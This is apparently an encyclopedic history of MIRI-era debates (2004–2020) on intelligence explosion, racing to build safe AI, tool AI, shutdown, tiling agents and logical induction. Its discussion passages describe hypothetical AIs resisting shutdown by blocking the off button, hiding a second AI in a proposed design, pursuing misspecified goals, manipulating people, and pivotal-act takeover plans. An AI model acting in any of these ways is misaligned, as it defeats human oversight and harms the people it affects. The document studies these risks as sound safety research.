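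In an intelligence combustion, *k* is slightly more than 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and its many intelligent agents already reinvest what they discover. In this scenario, AIs would gradually take over more of the work and growth would speed up, but no single AI would matter much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

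In an intelligence explosion, *k* is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly. Yudkowsky's main evidence was again human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to become exponentially harder. Humans also could not use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil evidence "incredibly oversimplified".

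The evolutionary argument counts against the most pessimistic fizzle scenario, but it is weaker evidence for an explosion, because a problem that was not getting harder for natural selection might still get harder for engineers. A high *k* also would not determine who wins. Yudkowsky asked whether one AI or "a global population of AIs" might pass the critical point. If the population passes it but no single member does, there is an intelligence explosion without a first mover.

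Yudkowsky did not claim to know the answer. He wanted each side to write down its curves of investment and return and say which curves the historical record ruled out. Hanson had asked him for much the same thing five years earlier.

### What would have counted against each side

By 2013 both sides had only indirect evidence. Yudkowsky cited hominid evolution, the slowness of neurons and the nuclear reactor. Hanson cited the history of economic growth, research on innovation, Engelbart's work, and the opinions of experienced AI researchers. Their disagreement was about what would happen when an AI did a large share of the work of improving AI, and neither had an example of that.

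Slow progress in ordinary AI could not refute Yudkowsky's view, because he expected progress to look flat until the threshold. It would have counted against his view if an AI did AI research about as well as people while the field kept improving at a moderate pace, if several projects stayed within a few months of each other as they passed the human level, or if important methods spread between companies before anyone could profit from having them alone.

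Hanson's view would have been less plausible if a small team had found one design change that put it far ahead of the field, and had kept its lead because others could not copy the change. A large gain from a simple general method with little hand-built knowledge would have been evidence against his emphasis on mental content, but it would not have shown that one project could keep the method to itself.

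## Whether a small, careful team should build it first, 2004–2014

If the first superhuman AI will decide humanity's future, someone has to make it safe. People in and around MIRI discussed four ways to do this. A careful team could build the AI before anyone else did. The team could instead study the safety problem and advise whoever was about to build one. Governments or researchers could delay everyone's work on superhuman AI. Or humanity could first make some people more intelligent and leave the problem to them.

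Yudkowsky preferred to build Friendly AI. He expected little from restrictions on AI but was more open to raising human intelligence. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered his ideas on enhancement to anyone who would pursue it, provided they had at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way round the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. He thought humanity was not paying enough attention for that to happen, and meanwhile computing power kept getting cheaper ("Moore's Law goes on ticking"). In his 2008 chapter on global risk, he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might change jobs if someone found a good enough method of enhancement.

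Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, wanted MIRI to reverse these priorities. He suggested in 2004 that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and by planning how to raise human intelligence once the technology existed. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as John von Neumann, and trying to delay all major AI projects until those people were adults, about twenty years after the first births.

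### Being first and being safe

In 2008, Shane Legg raised a practical objection to MIRI's plan. He said that a small group attempting the hardest version of the problem would probably not finish first. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that a team should build a powerful AGI only after finding an extremely robust solution to the safety problem. Legg thought that a team without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important parts of that problem. He also expected safety to take longer to solve than AGI, and MIRI was using fewer of the available methods than its rivals. If MIRI came second, its work would probably not affect the future.

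Another reader replied that in that case "we're all doomed". Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter, answered that there is no point in reaching AGI faster unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. He argued that a team that leaves out safety to save time is only working toward destruction. Yudkowsky denied that anyone could leave safety out and add it later, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." In his view, Friendly AI research was AGI research with most designs ruled out as unstable.

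Legg and Nesov were each looking at one factor in a product. Let *p* be the chance that the careful team is first, *q* the chance that its AI turns out well, and *r* the chance that a rival's AI turns out well. The chance of a good outcome is then

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r* + *p*(*q* − *r*).

The team raises the chance of a safe outcome by *p*(*q* − *r*). This is zero if the team cannot win (*p* = 0), as Legg worried, or if its AI is no safer than the rival's (*q* = *r*), as Nesov worried.

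Carl Shulman pointed out in the same thread that dropping a precaution to beat someone more reckless is not always wrong. It goes wrong, he wrote, when people apply the argument in a biased way. As an invented example, suppose a rival's AI has a 10% chance of turning out well. A slow team with a 5% chance of winning, and an 80% chance that its AI turns out well if it wins, raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 3.5 percentage points. A hurried team with a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of a good AI raises it by 4 points. But if the hurried team has overestimated itself and the 20% is really 5%, it lowers the overall chance by 2 points. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the team's estimate of its own AI, which a team under pressure to win is badly placed to make.

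A reader who came to the thread two years later suggested that MIRI might not have to win the race. If Yudkowsky finished his safety work while somebody else was finishing an AGI, the two might be "combinable to some extent". That could depend on whether one can add safety to a system that other people designed without it.

### Karnofsky's critique and tool AI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends the best to donors. By June 2010 he believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think giving money to MIRI was a good way to help (GiveWell 2010). The next year he argued about this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn hoped for research on devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it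 behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody could judge the value of such tools while the AI they were meant for was an unknown number of years away.

Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Part of it concerned how badly MIRI had been run, and MIRI's leaders largely agreed. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined in September 2011 and soon became executive director, said that when he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. One reader asked, if MIRI had ignored the basic books on running a nonprofit, how likely it was that its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers also came from ignoring basics. The lack of a donor database is weak evidence about anyone's mathematics, but it is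 better evidence about whether a group notices what it doesn't know, which matters a great deal if the group may get only one try.

People argued most about the critique's distinction between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which Karnofsky calls Google Maps "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". Google Maps only shows a route, which the user can take or ignore. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, and it bothered him that MIRI had published almost nothing on the possibility. He sketched such a program for Tallinn. It works out what the user wants and turns this into a score. It uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and finds the best action. It then reports that action and its predicted consequences, and stops.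 This is the planning machine that Yudkowsky had described, with a model *P* and a utility function *U*, except that it prints its choice instead of acting on it.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argued that each line of the sketch hid an unsolved problem. No computer can check every possible action, so the program would need a cleverer way to search. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how clever the search would have to be. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position, and they did it by understanding the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. To beat humanity at such problems, a planner would also have to do original research and write code.

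Reporting the plan is also hard. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and if an AI prints a DNA sequence and says that the resulting protein cures cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the AI for plans whose results its user correctly foresees is an obvious remedy, but it might fail, as in an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI truthfully answers that the disease will soon kill him, because it predicts that he will then kill himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost, and everyone understood the AI's report.

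Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally gives advice rather than acting. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post made the same point from experience. He would write a program that answered a question, and once its answers were reliable, he would let it act on its own so that he had to deal with it as little as possible.

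These replies show that a tool is not safe just because it only gives advice, but they don't show that it is as dangerous as an agent. When a reader summarized MIRI's position as "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent", Yudkowsky said he did not believe that and had not meant to say the two were equally safe. The administrator's remark is probably the greater difficulty for Karnofsky, because people will turn tools into agents themselves to save time, without any superhuman trickery.

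### Can safety be added to a system that learns?

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again, along with two scientists from Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript of the discussion, and MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements once all five were happy with it.

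Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing some AGI project, thirty years later, results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". He knew of no technique for turning a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from programs that only need to work most of the time. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrow AI programs, which nobody who put safety first would build.

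Steinhardt replied that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in the process they could add it. Designing for safety from the beginning would take the least technical work but far more outreach, because somebody would have to persuade builders to do it. A method that worked on a nearly finished system would need much less persuasion, because its users would not have to start again. Steinhardt had turned a yes-or-no question into one about how much technical work and outreach each approach would take. MIRI could not expect to persuade every AI company, so on his account it had a reason to work on methods that could be added late.

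Amodei asked at what point in its construction an AI became dangerous. He said engineers were already training vision systems without any thought for safety and without knowing exactly how they worked. If Google had a system in ten or twenty years that saw as well as a human, would any AI containing it be unsafe? If a builder stacked eighty such modules, at what level would the system's overall goals begin to matter? MIRI's answer seemed to him to be the very lowest level, and he did not see why.

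Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to put a learned vision system into a Friendly AI, as long as it ran on a well-understood algorithm and only described the world. He worried about learned parts that chose actions, above all actions by which the AI changed itself. He thought individual pieces of a system built without regard for safety could perhaps be used in a safe one, but he doubted that anyone could make the whole system safe afterward. For the worst kind of system, he thought fifty more years of research might make its output usable. In effect, he too accepted that the difficulty of adding safety was a matter of degree, though he thought adding it late would be too difficult in practice. His distinction between describing the world and choosing actions has since become hard to apply, because in today's language models a single trained network does both.

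### What good behaviour proves

Steinhardt hoped for statistical guarantees that an AI would behave well, and thought that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted such guarantees only for the conditions in which the AI had been tested. If we start with no idea of an AI's failure rate and it then passes *n* independent tests, a standard estimate of the chance that it fails the next one is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or just under 1 in 1,000 after a thousand tests. Yudkowsky accepted a figure of this size when the next test came from the same conditions as the earlier ones. But a machine that becomes superintelligent meets conditions that no earlier test included, so the estimate doesn't apply to its next action.

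Self-modification makes the problem worse if each change carries its own risk. If every rewrite has a 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the AI has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of keeping them intact through a thousand rewrites, and almost no chance through ten thousand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI to use ordinary probabilistic reasoning about the outside world, but something close to mathematical proof when changing itself.

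Yudkowsky returned to his smiley-face example from 2004, in which an AI pursues smiles. As long as the AI can produce smiles only by making people happy, it passes every test. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world was very brittle. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, and that a system that coped so badly with change would never become intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the AI's model was fine. He said that the AI could tell smiles from happiness and had pursued smiles all along, and that its programmers had misunderstood this.

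Yudkowsky's answer works against the objection as they put it, because an AI gets feedback on mistaken beliefs that it doesn't get on mistaken goals. If it believes that things fall upwards, its predictions fail and it can correct the belief. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, nothing that happens in the world will show it that they are. When Amodei suggested that making an AI safe might go together with making it work, Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe.

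They then asked whether an AI would have the concept of what people want. Yudkowsky thought it would not. He argued that to manipulate people, a machine needs to know what makes them say yes, including every way of fooling them, but has no reason to distinguish a crack addict's life from a fulfilled one. Steinhardt expected that an AI would form concepts of all the things people care about in order to predict them. The concept of "actual desires" might be one of a thousand such concepts, with nothing connecting it to the AI's actions. Steinhardt seems to have been right that an AI would form these concepts, since language models that learned to predict human writing can explain the difference between a smile and happiness. The remaining problem, which he and Yudkowsky both regarded as real, is connecting the right concept to the AI's actions.

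Steinhardt thought companies would have good reasons to work on that problem long before superhuman AI, since people would want machines to do tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Researchers were already inferring a driver's preferences from how he drove, though only by adjusting a few settings for features such as bumpy or slippery road. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general version, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years", said Yudkowsky. It stopped being true about four years later, in 2017, when a group of researchers including Amodei and Legg trained AI systems on human judgements about which of two behaviours was better.

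### The shutdown button

Near the end of the meeting Yudkowsky proposed a small test problem, which was to describe an AI that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads a single digit from outside and stops whenever the digit is 1. Such a wrapper can go around any algorithm, so this is a clear case of adding safety afterwards. Yudkowsky objected that it was a property of the machine and had nothing to do with the mind running on it. An AI that wants to build a tall stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if it stops. If it sees a hand moving towards the off button, it has a reason to block the hand, and the wrapper does not remove that reason. Steinhardt agreed that his program would not solve this version of the problem. He thought the hard version was important, but that researchers should solve several others first.

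The example shows that adding a wrapper late is enough only if the system cannot plan around it. Otherwise, people have to change the system's goals or notice its plan in time to stop it.

Amodei hoped that people would be able to see an AI's plan. If an AI designed a malaria cure and secretly included a second, smaller AI in the design, he expected tools for inspecting its reasoning to reveal this. Yudkowsky imagined that the inspectors would find a component labelled as something like a malaria cure efficiency enhancer, with an explanation too long to follow. But he conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because the inner workings of AI were easier to understand than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

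They also disagreed about how hard people would try to understand their methods. Yudkowsky said that AI researchers look first for methods that work and only later, if it is easy, for an explanation of why. Steinhardt thought the two went together, because people have to understand a program to debug it. When Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost, Steinhardt told him, "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around." Yudkowsky did distinguish the newer deep networks from the older ones, whose admirers he thought had enjoyed not understanding them. Still, saying in 2013 that neural networks had lost was a strange mistake for someone planning the safety of future AI, and it supports Karnofsky's advice that MIRI spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field.

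### A small team or a whole field

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was far too hard for MIRI, and summed up his 2012 critique as "Our odds of doing this, without this tool, are basically zero." He thought the problem needed better AI to help with it, and a large community of excellent academics, like the one that works on string theory. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time for such tools. He would have liked a large field, but could not picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI and nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognized a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with the government taking control of it.

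Yudkowsky had another reason to rely on a small group. He said that people who proposed solutions to the Friendly AI problem hardly ever asked how their own ideas could fail, although computer security experts do this routinely. Amodei thought this argument was circular, because Yudkowsky's evidence that others lacked the skill came entirely from a subject that hardly anyone but MIRI took seriously. Karnofsky expected academics to become much more sensible about the subject once they worked on it properly, as they had in other fields. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good theory of why others made so little progress. He had only observed the pattern and assumed it would continue.

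In January 2014, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that the barrier between MIRI and other researchers was more about culture than argument (MIRI, 2014). He would present AI safety as a matter of avoiding unacceptable errors in software that people increasingly rely on. In another conversation that month, recorded in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether their whole disagreement might come from different pictures of how AI would unfold, and Karnofsky thought that was possible. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were so concerned about timing that they wondered if faster economic growth was bad for the world, because extra money and researchers speed up work on AI's abilities more easily than work on its safety. They were much less sure of this than of the intelligence explosion.

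### Did MIRI mean to build it?

The record up to 2013 shows that Yudkowsky thought a small, careful team should build the first superhuman AI. The evidence includes the purpose stated in MIRI's early tax filings and a video posted online in 2011, in which he said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build it, since somebody had to. He opened the October 2013 meeting by saying that civilization was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". But he added that the work need not happen in "MIRI's basement", provided the project took safety seriously enough.

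Muehlhauser saw it differently, even though he ran MIRI. Around the same time he wrote that the most likely good outcome did not involve MIRI building most of a Friendly AI, but that MIRI might have to try if no larger group would, especially if AGI came within about twenty years. At the meeting with Karnofsky he called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. The mathematical research MIRI had turned to that year suited both views, since it would be useful to MIRI and to anyone else who took safety seriously.

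People disputed this history in the comments under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025). Dai had first written that MIRI planned for its AI to take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that in a decade of talking to MIRI's researchers, he had understood their plan as making progress on alignment, building a public field, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered discussions of pivotal acts, single large interventions that would stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI. One example was an AI that melted all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, her colleagues told her that this was much too small. She also thought it was unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. Habryka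 answered that planning to take over the world is very different from saying what someone with a powerful AI ought to do with it.

According to a 2013 passage Taylor found, Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai changed his wording to "world-altering" but kept his main claim. Much of the disagreement arises because Habryka was describing the years after 2013, when MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI, while Dai was describing the years before. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who came to work on the problem in 2015, already believed that there had been a plan for an all-powerful AI around 2004, but had thought mainly about a minimal one that could shut down AI research. Dai's explanation seems the best. He said that people at MIRI had different plans, and that Yudkowsky was both the keenest to build and the most influential.

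### Was it a bad plan even then?

MIRI's defenders can say that the plan was worth trying because nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, but Dai argued that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Yudkowsky would have built his own controversial theory of ethics into a machine that decided everyone's future. At some point a small group would have held power over the whole world without the consent of everyone else, most of whom would have refused. Dai also blamed the plan for drawing others into the race. His strongest argument was that a small team working quickly and in secret could never be justified in believing that it had found every flaw. The plan was therefore pointless if the team understood this, because it would never switch its AI on, and reckless if it didn't.

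Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended MIRI's plan, partly as devil's advocate. He had always understood the case for it to be that the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute that case. He argued that whoever builds the first superhuman AI will probably use a doubtful theory of ethics, miss hidden problems, end up with enormous power and act without the world's consent. An international project might have fairer procedures, but he did not expect it to end better.

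In terms of the earlier formula, Byrnes was saying that *r* is so low that even a modest *q* would be an improvement, and Dai that a small team cannot know its own *q*. Both can be true, in which case the choice depends on whether there is an option that avoids the race.

Dai still proposed delaying AI and raising human intelligence. Byrnes pointed out that the world already has geniuses, and that they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. More geniuses would speed up both kinds of research, and humanity would reach the same outcome sooner. This is a serious objection to enhancement without a delay. It has less force against Dai's full proposal, which was to hold back AI until the new researchers had grown up. But that proposal depends mostly on the delay, and Byrnes thought AI could be delayed only for a limited time.

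Benson-Tilsen did not accept that such a project had to be either pointless or reckless. A team could try to solve the problem, check its solution many times, and build nothing if the solution failed. Dai answered with an example from cryptography. Experts have published proofs that a system was secure, and although every researcher in the field had a reason to look for mistakes, someone broke the system years later because the proof made a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is much simpler than AI safety, and a secret project would not have had those outside critics. Benson-Tilsen thought this argument went too far, since experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack. Dai would have been more comfortable with years of scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers, but MIRI's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out.

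MIRI's later actions give some support to Benson-Tilsen. Habryka recalled that Shulman had defended small teams in 2011 by arguing that they could hold themselves to high standards and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. MIRI did stop when its later research failed, but its ideas had fallen far short of a working design, which made stopping fairly easy. Dai thought it was lucky that the ideas had not come close to working, because he suspected that the team would then have gone ahead.

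## MIRI's research, from self-modifying agents to a limited system, 2012–2020

In early 2013 MIRI gave up most of its public outreach to concentrate on mathematics. Singularity University acquired MIRI's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. A new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over MIRI's work training people in rationality. MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would do much good. More prestigious research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had also begun speaking to the public about AI risk.

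MIRI narrowed its research as well. It divided the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematical ones, which a mathematician could start on at once, and philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematics over time, as Claude Shannon had done for the idea of information in 1948, but for the moment it would mostly leave them alone. It would also spend less on strategy, meaning research on how AI will develop and what anyone can do about it.

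Few people could do good work on strategy, and newcomers were slow to catch up because much of the existing analysis was unwritten. MIRI had an advantage in technical research, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. MIRI also expected mathematics to gain academic attention more easily. Papers on strategy are speculative, cross several disciplines and depend on assumptions that many researchers reject, while a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to humanity. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours.

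Academic attention helped MIRI less than it had hoped. MIRI held five workshops in 2013 for 35 researchers, only three of whom had faculty posts. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI (FAI) research that year as in all previous years combined, but the workshops led to less independent work than he had expected. The most useful contributions came from people who were thinking about Friendly AI itself. Others could work all day on something very similar that had "no discernable value to FAI theory". This weakens the case for seeking academic attention, which was attractive because mathematicians would not have to share MIRI's concerns.

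### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI still wanted a self-improving AI with humane values, so it needed to know how an AI could rewrite itself without losing those values. Muehlhauser described one possible design in a January 2014 conversation (paraphrased in Steinhardt and Muehlhauser 2014). The AI would use whatever methods worked for vision and movement, but a small core would make its decisions, and engineers would verify that core mathematically. Engineers had already verified seL4, the central part of an operating system, in this way.

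An AI of this kind could require a proof that a new version of its core is safe before accepting it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed why the obvious form of this requirement fails. The paper called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building another agent very like itself, with similar goals, which would then approve another, as the same tile repeats across a floor.

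Take an agent that reasons in a formal theory T, such as arithmetic with its axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action *b* only if it can prove in T that *b* leads to its goal G, written *b* → G. It is considering whether to build a successor that is faster but follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance what the successor will do, since an agent that could do that would hardly need the successor. So it has to argue in general:

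1. The successor does *b* only if it has proved *b* → G in T.
2. If T proves *b* → G, then *b* → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The agent has to prove the second step inside T, even though the step seems safe to assume. The formula □φ stands for "T proves φ", which arithmetic can express because proofs can be coded as numbers. T must therefore prove □φ → φ for every φ the successor might rely on.

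The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ only if T already proves φ. His theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The new theory then proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
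3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the new theory has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory must therefore be inconsistent.
5. This means that T contradicts "φ is false", so T proves φ.

If T proves □φ → φ for every φ, it also proves every φ, including 0 = 1. An agent that used such a theory could prove that every action leads to its goal.

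The agent can fully trust a successor only if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred generations, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a million times could start with a higher-numbered theory, but each rewrite would leave it able to prove less, and eventually it would have to stop rewriting itself.

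Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways round this. One, the "infinite waterfall", is an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, with a technical condition at every step that keeps the sequence from contradicting itself. Another, "parametric polymorphism", came from Benya Fallenstein's work at MIRI's April 2013 workshop and uses a theory containing an unspecified whole number κ. When an agent sees that its successor has proved something about κ, it may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Every generation can use the same theory, because κ has no definite value that could run out. But the agent proves only that things will go well for κ more steps, not that they will go well for ever.

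An agent can also trust its future versions too much. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it can prove that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no need to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button, even though each had a proof that a later one would.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) described agents that could approve similar successors if they could prove that their environment had certain convenient properties. Nate Soares had taught himself the necessary mathematics from MIRI's reading list to attend a 2013 workshop, and he later succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. By 2018 he had found a solution to the original version of the problem, and he said that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

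The obstacle affects agents that rely on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which some of those agents tile. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its successor escapes Löb's theorem, but it still faces the problem Yudkowsky raised in October 2013, that small risks add up over thousands of rewrites. The theorem was therefore never a reason to think safe self-improvement impossible. MIRI was bothered that nobody could describe even an idealized agent with good grounds for trusting an improved version of itself.

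### Agent foundations and logical induction

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI reported that AI researchers who had started to take the risk seriously were asking what they and their students could do about it. MIRI's answer was the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which became known as the agent foundations agenda. Most of it concerned how to design an agent whose reasoning people could understand well enough to rely on, and the rest concerned how to deal with the agent's goals and mistakes.

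| Topic | Question | Why a first superhuman AI would need an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical statement that one has had no time to prove or disprove? | It would have to judge what programs and designs will do before finishing the calculation |
| Naturalized induction | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? | It would need to understand that its own hardware is part of the world and can break or change |
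| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice? | With a bad rule, it might give in to threats that others make only because they expect it to |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a cleverer one whose actions it cannot foresee? | It would have to keep its goals as it improved itself |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a flawed system? | Its makers would probably get something wrong |
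| Value specification | How can people tell a system what they want? | It would pursue the goal they actually gave it |

MIRI graded its own progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, both topics in general theory, together scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance, which includes the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off, scored 1 in both years, although MIRI had predicted 3.

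The main success was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the probability that a distant digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1, even for someone who has not calculated it. Most people would say 10%, which seems a better answer, but the theory does not justify it.

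Logical induction supplies one using an imaginary market. For each mathematical statement, the market sells a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price serves as the statement's probability. Every day a program proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell using any strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The prices are good enough if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant's team found a procedure that sets prices this well. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the ticket for a far-off digit being 7 will cost about 10 cents. If one can, some trader will exploit the pattern until the prices reflect it, often long before anyone has a proof. The market also comes to treat its own future prices as reliable, which gives it a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem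 rules out for proofs.

The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, and Soares (2018) said in *2018 Update* that it was not meant to be practical. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and the procedure provided one. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion". For example, when he was ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happened if you subtracted infinity from both sides. At twenty he no longer got stuck on such questions, because he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim an AI at a goal, and that they would have to clear up the confusion before they could state the alignment problem precisely.

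### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, tried to find out how good this work was. It sent MIRI's papers to seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of its own advisers, including Steinhardt and Amodei. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce the risk. The reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the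 work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. If it had been convinced, it would have given $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

The comparison with a graduate student was a little unfair. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid papers written with Paul Christiano, one of its advisers. Only two people had reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, called the reviews "a very valuable record of experts' responses". But MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence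 against MIRI, and MIRI had no quick way to learn from outsiders whether it was on the wrong track.

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

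Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that nobody should run a powerful AI without an account of what it is doing that gives good reason to expect it to be safe. He doubted that a complete mathematical theory of reasoning would provide this account, because he could not find a case in which such a theory had helped anyone predict or repair a real AI system. AIXI, an existing theory of this type that describes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, had at most inspired a few researchers. Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20%, then lowered it to 10% after allowing for other research, above all on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted someone to pursue MIRI's approach at about its existing scale, since hardly anyone outside MIRI would.

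Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this small decision was still a major source of security holes. Soares thought early mistakes in AI design could be just as hard to undo. He argued that any AI that reasons about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so people who understand logical uncertainty will understand the AI better and can prevent many kinds of failure. He did not claim that each of MIRI's problems corresponded to a particular disaster.

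That is a reasonable argument for basic research, but it depends on the theory describing the AI that people actually build. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, and nobody has found a useful way to analyse them as logical inductors or tiling agents. The reviewers had expected MIRI's work to help least in this situation.

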